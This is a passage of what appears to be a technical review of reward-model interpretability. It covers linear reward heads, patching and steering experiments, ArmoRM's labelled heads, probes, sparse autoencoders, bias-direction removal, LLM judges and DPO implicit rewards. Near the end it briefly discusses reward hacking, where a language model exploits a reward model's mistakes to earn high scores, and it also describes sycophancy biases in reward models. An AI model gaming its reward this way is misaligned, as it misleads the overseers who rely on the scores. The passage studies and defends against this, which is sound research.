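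A more likely explanation is that the library copies activations position by position, only up to the length of the shorter sequence. If the preferred response is longer, its last position keeps its original activation. The last feed-forward layer processes each position separately and the score depends only on the last position, so patching this layer has exactly zero effect. If the preferred response is shorter, its last position receives an activation from partway through the rejected response, while attribution compares the two responses at their last tokens. Earlier components can still affect the last position through later attention layers, so a difference in length biases patching towards early components over late ones. Nadaf doesn't give the lengths of the tested pairs.

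McGrath and colleagues' results also support this. In their language model, attribution and patching disagreed in most layers but agreed in the late ones, as expected when few or no layers follow. Aligning the last tokens before patching would be a simple way to check Nadaf's experiment, because the last feed-forward layer's patching effect should then roughly match its attribution.

The effect of the first feed-forward layer also needs careful interpretation. Patching this one layer changed the score by 30.31, whereas replacing every component's output would turn the preferred response's score into the rejected one's, a change of only 6.4 on average for helpfulness pairs. The layer's output depends heavily on the word at each position, so the patch probably combined parts of different words into a hidden state that no real text would produce. The library has an optional check for unnatural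 activations, but Nadaf reports no results from it here. The check's default threshold also looks far too low. It flags anything more than 2 standard deviations from the average, but its distance measure adds up deviations in all directions, so an ordinary sample from a 4,096-dimensional normal distribution is about √4096 = 64 away.

The experiment is also small, as Nadaf acknowledges, with one pair for each combination of quality and model. Three of the six correlations are statistically significant, and all three are negative, but the significance tests use the 64 components as the sample, so they can't show whether other pairs would give similar results. The general warning is sound, because direct and total effects are different quantities and the two differ greatly in language models. It is uncertain how much they differ in reward models.

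### Steering with concept vectors

Nadaf's other causal experiment steers the models with vectors for six concepts. For each concept, Nadaf collected pairs of texts with more and less of the quality, subtracted one hidden state from the other, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1. Call this vector v. The experiment then added αv to the hidden state at the last token, for six values of α between −2 and 2, and measured how much the score changed per unit of α. Nadaf calls this the causal slope. The table also shows each slope divided by the cosine between v and w:

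| Concept | Skywork, cosine with w | Skywork, slope | Skywork, slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM, cosine with w | ArmoRM, slope | ArmoRM, slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.085 |
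| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.102 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.079 |

Skywork's score changed along nearly perfect straight lines. Nadaf sees this as strong evidence that the model represents the concepts as linear directions. But by default, the library extracts and adds the vectors at the final layer, where only the normalisation and the head remain. Steering at the head's input is always linear, and since v has length 1,

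change in r = α (w·v) = α |w| × cosine of v and w

The normalisation alters this only slightly if αv is short compared with the hidden state, because the divisor then barely changes. The slope should therefore equal the cosine times a constant, which is the length of w after allowing for the normalisation. In Skywork the constant is about 2.9, and the ratio of slope to cosine is within 3% of that for all six concepts. The six cosines and any one slope are therefore enough to predict the other five slopes without running the model.

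For ArmoRM, the ratio varies by a factor of two, probably because the cosine uses the average of 19 weight vectors, which isn't the direction the model applies to a given prompt. Nadaf also notes that ArmoRM's slopes are only about 1% as large as Skywork's, but its scores are smaller by about the same factor. Moving one unit along the helpfulness vector changes Skywork's score by 13% of its average score gap on helpfulness pairs, and ArmoRM's by 10%.

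### What the cosines show

The algebra doesn't determine the cosines. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine is 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Skywork's cosines of 0.245 to 0.340 are 16 to 22 times as large, so the concept vectors and the reward direction are clearly related.

It is less clear that the concepts explain the relationship. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so if one vector points partly along w, the other should point partly against it. In Skywork, however, both cosines are positive and almost equal. This suggests that the vectors share a component, perhaps because the positive example texts were also fuller or better written than the negative ones.

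For a rough estimate, suppose each of the two vectors is the sum of a shared part and a specific part, and the specific parts are exactly opposite. The shared part then accounts for the average of the two cosines, 0.253, and the specific part for half their difference, 0.008, which is smaller than the typical cosine of a random vector. On these assumptions, almost none of the alignment comes from confidence or hedging.

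Nadaf's other measurements also suggest a shared component. The library computed a direction for each of four qualities from preferred and rejected responses, and in Skywork the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.534 to 0.917. Some overlap is unsurprising, since each direction contains whatever generally distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones. To help show what is specific to each concept, one could subtract the average of the six concept vectors from each vector and recompute its cosine with w.

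Changing the text gives different results from steering the hidden state. Nadaf scored pairs of responses written to differ in only one respect. Skywork gave lower scores to longer versions and to more authoritative ones, although adding the verbosity or confidence vector raised its scores. It also strongly penalised flattering agreement with a false claim, even though the agreement vector had the steepest positive slope. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. The shared component could also explain the agreement vector's slope. These results are tentative because each test used only two or three pairs.

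Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested hedging on a much larger scale in *One Bias After Another*, using questions from four benchmarks. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of otherwise identical answers and scored them with five reward models, including three newer Skywork models. All five gave a wrong answer a higher score without the hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Hedging therefore lowers the scores these models give, whereas Nadaf's hedging vector raised the score given by the older Skywork model.

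Fein and colleagues also made a concept vector p of length 1 from hedged and direct answers with the same content, which should reduce any shared component. They removed it by replacing each final hidden state h with h − (p·h)p. Because the head is linear, this changes the score by exactly −(p·h)(w·p), but that doesn't guarantee that the change is useful. Removing the vector reduced the bias against hedging in all five models without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. The same method did not work well for sycophancy or for biases towards the writing styles of particular language models. An intervention at the final hidden state can therefore be informative if researchers judge it by its effect on separate, labelled comparisons rather than by whether the score changes linearly.

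### Intervening before the last layer

Steering at an earlier layer is a stronger test because the rest of the network has to process the added vector. The steered score is F(h + αv), where F is the computation from that layer to the score, including attention, feed-forward layers and several normalisations. The score might not change, or it might rise at first and then fall. The cosine between v and w also doesn't determine the slope, so there is no reason to expect Skywork's constant ratio of 2.9.

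A linear response to steering would be weak evidence if the steps were very small, because any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. The size and sign of the effect matter more, as does how it compares with the effect of random vectors of the same length.

Experiments on language models show that steering at earlier layers often fails. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the layers where steering works depend strongly on the concept. It uses 500 difference vectors per concept at each layer and finds that steering tends to work best in layers where these vectors point in similar directions. Researchers can check this before they steer. The same check would help with Nadaf's concepts, because an average of difference vectors always has a direction, even if the individual vectors have little in common.

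Gilg and colleagues ran a steering test that could have failed. They asked the language model Gemma-3-27B to choose between two tasks, adding their preference vector to the hidden states of one task's tokens at layer 23 and subtracting it from those of the other. When the vector was scaled to 6% of the average hidden state's length, the model chose the favoured task about 99% of the time. Reversing the sign reduced this to about 1%, and a random vector of the same length had no effect. They had picked layer 23 in a smaller trial, which may have slightly inflated the result, but not enough to explain a swing from 1% to 99%.

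Steering had its effect mainly between layers 17 and 26, whereas probes for the model's preferences generalised best at layer 32, so the best layer for predicting a choice was different from the best layer for changing it. This difference can't arise at the input to a reward head, because the same vector w determines both the score and how the score responds to steering.

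## Labelled heads and the features that make up a reward

A linear head guarantees that a reward direction exists, but it doesn't show which qualities of a response move the hidden state along that direction. Some developers try to settle this in advance by giving a model several heads and training each one to predict a named rating, such as truthfulness. Other researchers look for the features that raise or lower a finished model's score. In both cases, some results follow from the arithmetic alone.

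### Nineteen heads and a gate

ArmoRM, the model that Nadaf compared with Skywork's, has 19 labelled heads. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how they were built. The team started from a Llama-3 8B reward model that already had a single Bradley–Terry head, froze its backbone and fitted the new heads by linear regression. Each head takes the final hidden state at the last token as input and predicts one kind of rating. The ratings came from eight datasets. Similar ratings from different datasets got separate heads, so helpfulness has two, one for ratings by 200 American annotators and one for ratings by GPT-4.

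A second network, the gate, combines the 19 predictions into one score. It reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues also found that most heads gave longer responses higher ratings, so they subtract a multiple of the verbosity head from each one. If gᵢ(x) is the gate's weight for head i on prompt x, the score is

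R = g₁(x)(r₁ − λ₁r_verbosity) + … + g₁₉(x)(r₁₉ − λ₁₉r_verbosity)

They chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted rating had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Every rᵢ is a dot product wᵢ·h, so the whole sum is too:

R = w(x)·h, where w(x) = g₁(x)(w₁ − λ₁w_verbosity) + … + g₁₉(x)(w₁₉ − λ₁₉w_verbosity)

For any one prompt, w(x) is a fixed vector, so two responses to that prompt are compared along a single direction, and all the guarantees of a single linear head still hold. The direction changes across prompts but always stays in the span of the 19 weight vectors. A model with k linear heads has at most k independent reward directions, so finding that ArmoRM's directions span no more than 19 of 4,096 dimensions would only reflect the number of heads.

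The gate can change which of two responses scores higher, depending on the prompt. Suppose a model has a correctness head (2, 0, 0) and a safety head (0, −1, 2), with no verbosity correction. Response P has hidden state (1, 1, 0) and scores 2 for correctness and −1 for safety. Response Q has hidden state (0.5, 0, 0.5) and scores 1 for both. On a mathematics prompt, the gate might give correctness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, so P would score 1.7 and Q would score 1. On a prompt about explosives, it might give correctness 0.2 and safety 0.8, so P would score −0.4 and Q would still score 1. No single vector could reproduce both rankings, because the hidden states are the same in both cases and the order is reversed.

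The gate can't explain why Nadaf's projected score gap appears earlier in ArmoRM than in Skywork, because that projection used the unweighted average of ArmoRM's 19 weight vectors.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the single-head model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from difficult chat comparisons, where the score rose from 65.1 to 76.8, and from reasoning, where it rose from 86.4 to 97.3. The hidden states were the same in both models, so they must have contained useful information that the original head didn't use, and regression collapse in that backbone can't have been complete. However, the new heads and gate were also trained on more data, including about a million preference pairs for the gate, so the comparison doesn't show that labelled heads are better than one head trained on the same data.

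The labels are a limited guide to what the coefficients mean. In the model card for ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues score an answer to the question "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?" The largest of the 19 coefficients is 0.199, for "code-complexity". The next largest in magnitude are −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction-following. The code-complexity head learned from ratings of programming answers, so its output on a list of adjectives has no obvious meaning. Training rewarded the gate for ranking pairs correctly, regardless of the heads' names. A head's influence on a comparison is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the two responses' ratings, so the coefficient alone doesn't measure that influence.

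### Probes that read the heads back

In 2026, an outside auditor tested whether ArmoRM's heads measure the qualities they are labelled with. One test used 1,600 responses from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. For each head, the auditor fitted a linear probe to predict from the final hidden state whether a response scored above that head's median. Accuracy ranged from 73.8% to 92.3%, which the auditor took to suggest that the model had learned something real for every head.

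But the heads and the probes take the same hidden state as input, so a probe could use wᵢ as its own weights and be right every time, even if the head's weights were random. These probes were less than 100% accurate because the auditor reduced each hidden state to its first 50 principal components before fitting them, and had only 1,600 examples.

We can estimate what a meaningless head would have scored. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and the 50 components hold a share s of a head's variance, the best possible accuracy is

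½ + arcsin(√s)/π

Those components hold 79.8% of the variance of the hidden states, so s should be about 0.8 for a random vector, which gives an accuracy of 85%. The probes for helpfulness and safety reached 86.9% and 87.7%. A head with a lower score must depend more on the smaller components, but the score doesn't show whether the head's label is right.

### Testing the heads against people's choices

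The auditor's other test measured how often each head gave the higher score to the response that people preferred. To pass, a head had to rank at least 65% of pairs correctly, and its average score margin in favor of the preferred response had to be reliably positive. Only one of the 19 heads passed on 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, while 17 passed on RewardBench.

On hh-rlhf, at least four of the other 18 heads differed reliably from chance. With 800 pairs, guessing would rarely produce an accuracy more than 4 points from 50%. Heads at 61.3%, 59.9% and 56.8% were therefore better than chance. The helpfulness head, at 42.9%, was reliably worse, so its scores tracked something that people in this dataset disliked.

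The choice of pairs may explain this. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one part of hh-rlhf and the less harmful one in another. The auditor took the first 800 pairs in the file instead of a random sample, so they may have come mainly from the harmlessness part. The preferred response there is often a short refusal, which a good helpfulness head should rate low. Heads for complexity and verbosity also scored below 40%, as we would expect if the preferred responses were short and simple.

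HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA, allows a more controlled test because people rated each response separately for five qualities on a scale from 0 to 4. The auditor used ordinary pairs and also built pairs in which one quality differed by at least 2 points and the other four by at most 1. The table gives the accuracy of the head with the matching label:

| Quality | hh-rlhf | HelpSteer2, ordinary pairs | HelpSteer2, pairs that differ mainly in this quality |
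|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The verbosity head clearly tracks verbosity, and the complexity head probably tracks complexity, though it was tested on only 35 pairs. Isolating the quality hardly helped for helpfulness and correctness. The auditor counted 18 of 19 heads as valid on the ordinary HelpSteer2 pairs, but four of the five heads in the table fall below the 65% threshold there, so the auditor must have used a looser standard for that count. HelpSteer2 is also not a fully independent test, because these five heads were trained on its predecessor, HelpSteer, which uses the same five qualities and scale.

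A more serious problem with the other heads is that the auditor reports results for "engagement", "relevance", "harmlessness" and "depth", none of which is in the list of 19 heads in ArmoRM's model card. Some results must therefore be mislabelled. The head that the auditor calls "readability" was the only one to pass on hh-rlhf and fell to 46.9% on ordinary HelpSteer2 pairs, which is how a safety head might behave. Matching the results to the heads' positions in the model would show which head produced each result. Until someone does this, the counts of 1 and 17 are more trustworthy than most statements about a particular head.

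### Why heads at right angles can agree

The auditor also found that many heads give similar scores. Of the 171 pairs of heads, 25 had a rank correlation above 0.7, and the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94. The heads' weight vectors are nonetheless nearly at right angles.

These two facts are compatible. Suppose two heads have the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. If the hidden states have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the axes, each head's score has a variance of 10 and their covariance is 9 − 1 = 8, so the scores have a correlation of 0.8. Both scores vary mostly with the first coordinate, because responses differ most along that axis. Cosines between weight vectors are therefore a poor guide to whether heads measure different things.

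The auditor attributes the agreement to pretraining, which would have included text where safety and helpfulness go together. Reward training could also explain it. The backbone had already been trained with a single Bradley–Terry head, and that loss spreads the hidden states along one direction, so any two heads with a component along it will tend to give similar scores. The ratings themselves could also be similar, since a wrong answer is seldom helpful. Fitting the same 19 heads to the original Llama-3 model would show how much of the agreement came from reward training.

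### Probes with labels from outside the model

A probe is more informative when its labels don't come from the model. *Probing Preference Representations* introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of this kind with six tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from an existing safety dataset and the others from HelpSteer. For each task, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to a reward model's frozen final hidden states, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 responses, and tested it on about 1,000 more. These classifiers can fail, because the architecture doesn't guarantee that the backbone represents these qualities linearly.

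On the easier version, which has two labels per task, the best model built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.6%, and the baseline version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 75.2%. If the baseline is the plain language model, reward training added only 4.4 points, and the model already had most of the information before that training. But it is unclear whether the baseline is the plain model, because the baselines are also described as trained on preference data.

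Several probes also appear to have learned nothing. Five reward models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three score exactly 82.2% on verbosity. Probes that give every response the most common label would produce these repeated scores. One small model, RM-Gemma-2B, scores 54.5% on the two-label harmlessness task and 45.5% on the three-label one. These scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if its probe labelled every response harmful in one task and harmless in the other.

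If RM-Gemma-2B's scores are what constant guessing achieves, guessing averages 74.4%, almost as good as the Llama-3.1 baseline. In that case, the reward models clearly beat guessing only on harmlessness, where the best of them scores 90.9% and guessing scores 54.5%. The Llama-3.1 baseline scores 80.4% on harmlessness, so reward training also seems to have changed the hidden states most on this task.

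The researchers then asked whether these accuracies predict how useful a reward model is. They trained ten reward models, using two sizes of Llama and five amounts of preference data from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. They used each one as the reward for training the same language model and measured how often the trained model beat the starting model. For all six qualities, probe accuracy on the harder version correlated with this win rate at above 0.8.

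That correlation could have been low, so it is evidence that the benchmark measures something relevant. But the ten models differ mainly in size and amount of data, and increasing either is likely to improve both probe accuracy and win rates. Comparing reward models of the same size with the same number of training pairs would be a harder test. It would also help to know whether ordinary accuracy on unseen pairs predicts the win rates equally well.

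Even an accurate probe can't show what w responds to, because the information it uses may lie at right angles to w. The second method has the same problem. It measures how far a response's hidden state is from the centres of clusters for each quality, and the researchers take a small distance as a sign that the reward relies on that quality. But moving the hidden state at right angles to w can change this distance without changing the reward.

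The distances did help with filtering training data. When the researchers discarded training samples that lay far from every cluster, the trained language model's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. A large distance may simply mean that the text is unfamiliar, which makes a reward model's score less reliable.

### Splitting a score into sparse features

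A sparse autoencoder offers a way to connect named features to w itself. This is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary vector, called a feature, will correspond to something a person can recognise. If fⱼ is the strength of feature j, dⱼ its vector and e whatever the sum fails to reproduce, then

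h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

and therefore

w·h = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e

Each feature adds its strength times w·dⱼ to the reward. In the three-dimensional example, w is (2, −1, 2) and the clear answer A is at (1, 0.5, 0.5). Suppose the dictionary describes A with a feature for short sentences, (1, 0, 0), at strength 0.9, and one for physical explanations, (0, 0.6, 0.8), at strength 0.6. The first contributes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the second 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the remainder 0.1. The total is w·h = 2.5.

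Like attribution to layers, this sum is exact for any w and any dictionary, including random ones. The split isn't unique either. Another dictionary might describe A with a single feature that points along (1, 0.5, 0.5), and that feature would then account for the whole 2.5.

The identity doesn't determine whether a few features account for most of the differences in score, whether a second autoencoder trained from a different random start finds the same features, or whether the features' names still fit on new text. The names need the most care. If a feature seems to represent short sentences, rewriting answers in shorter sentences should strengthen it and raise the score by about the predicted amount.

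*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a search for the features that most raise or lower the reward of a seven-billion-parameter model. The search was meant to check whether the model rewards qualities like honesty and helpfulness, or things its developers never intended, such as words related to weddings. The autoencoders read intermediate layers, where a feature's product with w doesn't give its effect on the reward, because later layers still transform the feature. That effect has to be measured, and it can be zero.

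A reward model can also include the autoencoder, so that the head computes the reward directly from the feature strengths, r = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + …. The model then has no single reward direction in h, because the strengths depend on h non-linearly, but it has one in the much larger space of features. This design allows direct control over each feature's effect, since changing v₁ by δ changes the reward for every response by δf₁. Lowering the weight on a feature labelled "flattery" reduces the reward for flattery only if the label is accurate.

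### Removing a direction from the reward

Fein and colleagues took the most direct route to finding out what w responds to. For each suspected bias they built a vector p in the same way as for hedging, from the average difference between examples with and without the quality. Removing p from the final hidden state amounts to editing the head, because

w·(h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h

The edited model is another standard reward model, with a new reward direction at right angles to p.

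On the examples that define p, removing p makes the two groups' average scores equal for any w and any two groups of texts, because the average difference between the groups points exactly along p. The experiment is informative because Fein and colleagues also tested the edited models on other questions and checked whether they could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If p had also carried the signal for correctness, the edit would have removed that signal too.

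The length test used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. It compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, then with a correct one rewritten to be more than twice as long. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer equally often in both cases. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer. The three Skywork models and the AllenAI model are recent, while the DeBERTa model dates from 2023.

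| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before | Verbose correct answer, before | Concise, after removal | Verbose, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

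DeBERTa favoured long answers and the newer models penalised them, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected for the older bias. Removing one direction narrowed the gap in all five models, though the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be reliable. The four newer models kept their accuracy on concise answers. DeBERTa's 83.7% accuracy came almost entirely from its preference for length, and without that preference it did slightly worse than guessing.

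The results for hedging were stronger. Before the edit, hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by between 9.4 and 30.6 points. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a 1.8-point drop to a 3.6-point gain. The edited models also tended to prefer the direct version of an answer on questions they had ranked correctly and the hedged version on questions they had got wrong, so something other than p must carry information about the model's own reliability.

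Position bias, a preference for answers at a particular place in a list of options, was harder to remove. For multiple-choice questions, Fein and colleagues removed one direction for each position, after making the directions perpendicular to one another. On GSM8K, this cut the variation in DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6. Overall, the bias fell reliably in three of the five models.

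A direction built from one kind of text may not represent the same thing in another. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of prompts, the AllenAI model's scores already correlated with length at 0.37. Removing the length direction built from GSM8K raised the correlation to 0.44, because the edit corrected a penalty on long mathematics answers and so pushed the model further towards long responses outside mathematics. When Fein and colleagues built a new length direction from general prompts and had each model pick among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

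The edits also provide evidence against regression collapse. If reward training had pushed every final hidden state onto the line through w, p would lie on that line too, and removing it would give all responses the same score. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2, so about three quarters of the gap lay along that direction. But accuracy changed by less than one point in all three Skywork models. Their final hidden states must therefore separate better responses from worse ones along several directions.

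### Failures that one direction doesn't capture

The method failed on sycophancy in this experiment. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and measured how often the reward model accepted it. When they removed a direction for agreement, the models often stopped accepting good suggestions as well as bad ones. On a set of questions from BigBench, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of accepting wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its rate for helpful ones fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On GSM8K, AllenAI's model accepted wrong suggestions more often after the edit, 88.7% of the time instead of 75.6%.

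To test whether each bias occupies a single direction, they trained a linear classifier to detect it in the final hidden states, removed the direction the classifier used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. They scored the classifiers by AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. For hedging, the first classifier scored between 0.81 and 1.00 and the second between 0.52 and 0.56, so one direction held nearly all the linearly readable information. The results for length were similar except in the smallest Skywork model, where the second classifier still reached 0.77.

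For sycophancy, the classifier had to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one, and it initially scored only 0.49 to 0.77. The two kinds of agreement look very similar in the final hidden state, which would explain why removing agreement suppresses both.

The evidence is weaker for the reward models' preference for particular language models' writing styles, which Fein and colleagues also class as too complex for one direction. The first classifier scored 0.66 to 0.85, and the second scored below 0.54 in four of the five reward models, much as it did for hedging. By this test, style looks like a weaker signal that also lies mostly along one direction, though the classifier may miss any non-linear part of the preference.

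Some failures do seem to need several directions. Reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's mistakes, can take many forms. Removing several directions from w at once has made eight reward models harder to exploit without harming their general performance. This edit needs only a small set of examples, each pairing a good response with one that exploits the reward model.

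## Preference directions in models that have no reward head

A standard reward model has a reward direction because its last layer is a single row of weights. Some judge models score text without a reward head, and ordinary language models choose between options without one. Finding a preference direction in these models may be more significant, depending on where in the network researchers look.

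### Judges that answer with one word

*Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes a verifier that adds no new layer to the language model. The model's input is a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the reward is the probability of "Yes" as the next token. Training is ordinary next-token prediction, with "Yes" as the target after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones.

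If u_t is token t's row in the output matrix, the token's probability is exp(u_t·h) divided by the sum of such terms over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for "Yes" and "No", so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

log(P(Yes) / P(No)) = (u_yes − u_no)·h

This is a reward head with w = u_yes − u_no and no bias. For example, in three dimensions, u_yes = (1, 0, 1) and u_no = (−1, 1, −1) give w = (2, −1, 2), the same vector as in the earlier examples. The clear answer, at (1, 0.5, 0.5), has log-odds of 2.5, and the rambling one, at (0.5, 1, 0.5), has log-odds of 1. If other tokens have negligible probability, the judge's probability of "Yes" is 92% for the clear answer and 73% for the rambling one.

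The guarantees of a linear head therefore apply to this judge too. Any two tokens have such a direction, even "Tuesday" and "banana", so the existence of one for "Yes" and "No" isn't evidence about how the model represents quality. A new reward head is random before preference training, but pretraining has already fitted u_yes and u_no to the way people use these words, so the model may judge answers fairly well without any preference data.

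The formula is exact for the log-odds but not for P(Yes), which also depends on how much probability goes to other tokens. Suppose one answer gets 60% "Yes" and 30% "No", while another gets 50% "Yes" and 10% "No". The first has the higher P(Yes) but the lower odds. Training on Yes/No targets should make such cases rare, because it pushes the probability of all other tokens towards zero.

The same algebra applies to a judge that reads two responses and answers A or B, with u_A − u_B as the direction. Here h depends on both responses and their order. The formula doesn't force the log-odds to change sign when the responses are swapped, so the judge can favour whichever comes first. A judge that gives ratings from 1 to 5 has a fixed vector for the log-odds between each pair of ratings. But if the score is the probability-weighted average rating, no single vector gives it exactly, because the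 average is a non-linear function of h.

### Information that doesn't reach the verdict

The direction that best predicts quality in an LLM judge's hidden states may differ from the one that produces its verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a small probe on judges' frozen hidden states scored 0.846 on LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, and outperformed the judges' own verdicts. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Haldar, Cho and colleagues studied Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as they rated summaries. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that separated high-scoring from low-scoring summaries, then fitted probes, each using a few dozen features, to experts' ratings. The probes usually agreed with the experts better than the judges' scores did.

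These probes could have failed, since no output weight encodes an expert's opinion. The probes were trained on labelled examples, while the judges were given a prompt, so part of the gain may come from learning the experts' particular standards. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that probes were useful when the judge's output probabilities were poorly calibrated, as with Qwen3 14B under weighted scoring.

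Hidden states can also show that a verdict is unreliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used linear probes on the hidden states of four judge models, taken before the verdict, to predict whether the verdict would change if the two responses swapped places. Probes fitted on the JudgeBench benchmark also worked on MT-Bench without adaptation. The researchers describe this as predictive signal and don't claim that the judges use it.

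### Rewards that no single vector can read

Implicit reward models have no built-in direction for the whole response. They usually come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward compares the probability that the trained model gives to a response with the probability from a reference model, usually a copy from before training:

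reward = β × sum over tokens of [log P(token) − log P_ref(token)]

Here β is a positive constant, and each probability depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Writing h_k for the final hidden state just before token k, the trained model's part of each term is

log P(token k) = u_k·h_k − log(sum over the vocabulary of exp(u_v·h_k))

where u_k is the output vector of the token that actually comes next. A 200-token response therefore involves 200 hidden states in each of two networks. The output vector changes from token to token, and the logarithm of the sum is non-linear. If a linear probe on the last hidden state could predict this reward accurately, that would be a real finding, because the formula doesn't guarantee it.

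One-token responses can be compared directly with a reward head because both responses share the prompt's hidden state h. The trained model's part of the score gap is β(u⁺ − u⁻)·h, where u⁺ and u⁻ are the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, so each pair of tokens has its own direction. An explicit reward model instead uses the same direction w for every pair, and its hidden state changes with the response.

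Razin and colleagues use this case to prove that an implicit model can fail completely on new words. Suppose the backbone is frozen and the training pairs prefer "yes" to "no". Training on the score gap changes only the output vectors u_yes and u_no, so the vectors for "certainly" and "nope" don't change. Since the reward measures change from the reference model, "certainly" and "nope" keep equal rewards, and the model's accuracy on that pair is no better than chance. An explicit model can rank them correctly if their hidden states resemble those of "yes" and "no" respectively.

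With longer responses, an implicit model can do worse than guessing. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so raising the probability of "yes" can lower that of other words that fit the same place, such as "absolutely", and lowering "no" can raise "nope". Training can therefore move the probability of a paraphrase in the opposite direction from that of the response it restates.

### The same pairs with different readouts

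Razin and colleagues tested this by training explicit and implicit models from the same four language models, on the same data and with the same loss. They trained all the weights, including the backbone's, on 80 prompts from their agree-or-disagree task. The chosen responses included "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones included "My judgement: never". The paraphrases included "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

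| Responses | Explicit model, accuracy | Implicit model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrased, training prompts | 1.0 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased, new prompts | 1.0 | 0.019 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so the implicit models had learned the paraphrases almost exactly backwards. But there were only two paraphrases of each kind, so this extreme result may depend on their wording.

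The effect was smaller on more realistic data. The researchers trained six language models of one to eight billion parameters on either 2,000 general chat comparisons from UltraFeedback or 1,000 mathematics comparisons from RewardMATH. They also trained Yes/No judges on the same data. The table gives average accuracies, where "Reworded" means paraphrased or translated responses for the chat models and a different set of mathematics problems for the mathematics models.

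| Training data and test | Explicit | Yes/No judge | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, same kind of data | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Chat, reworded | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| Chat, tested on mathematics and code | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics, same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics, reworded | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics, tested on chat and code | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

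The Yes/No judges behaved much more like the explicit models than the implicit ones. Judges and explicit models both read a hidden state computed from the whole response, so they can score two wordings similarly if the backbone represents them similarly. The implicit models' 10-point lead in the third row comes mainly from RewardBench's mathematics problems, where they scored 73.7% and the explicit models scored 51.3%, barely above chance. The implicit models also led on code but tied on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for the leads in mathematics and code.

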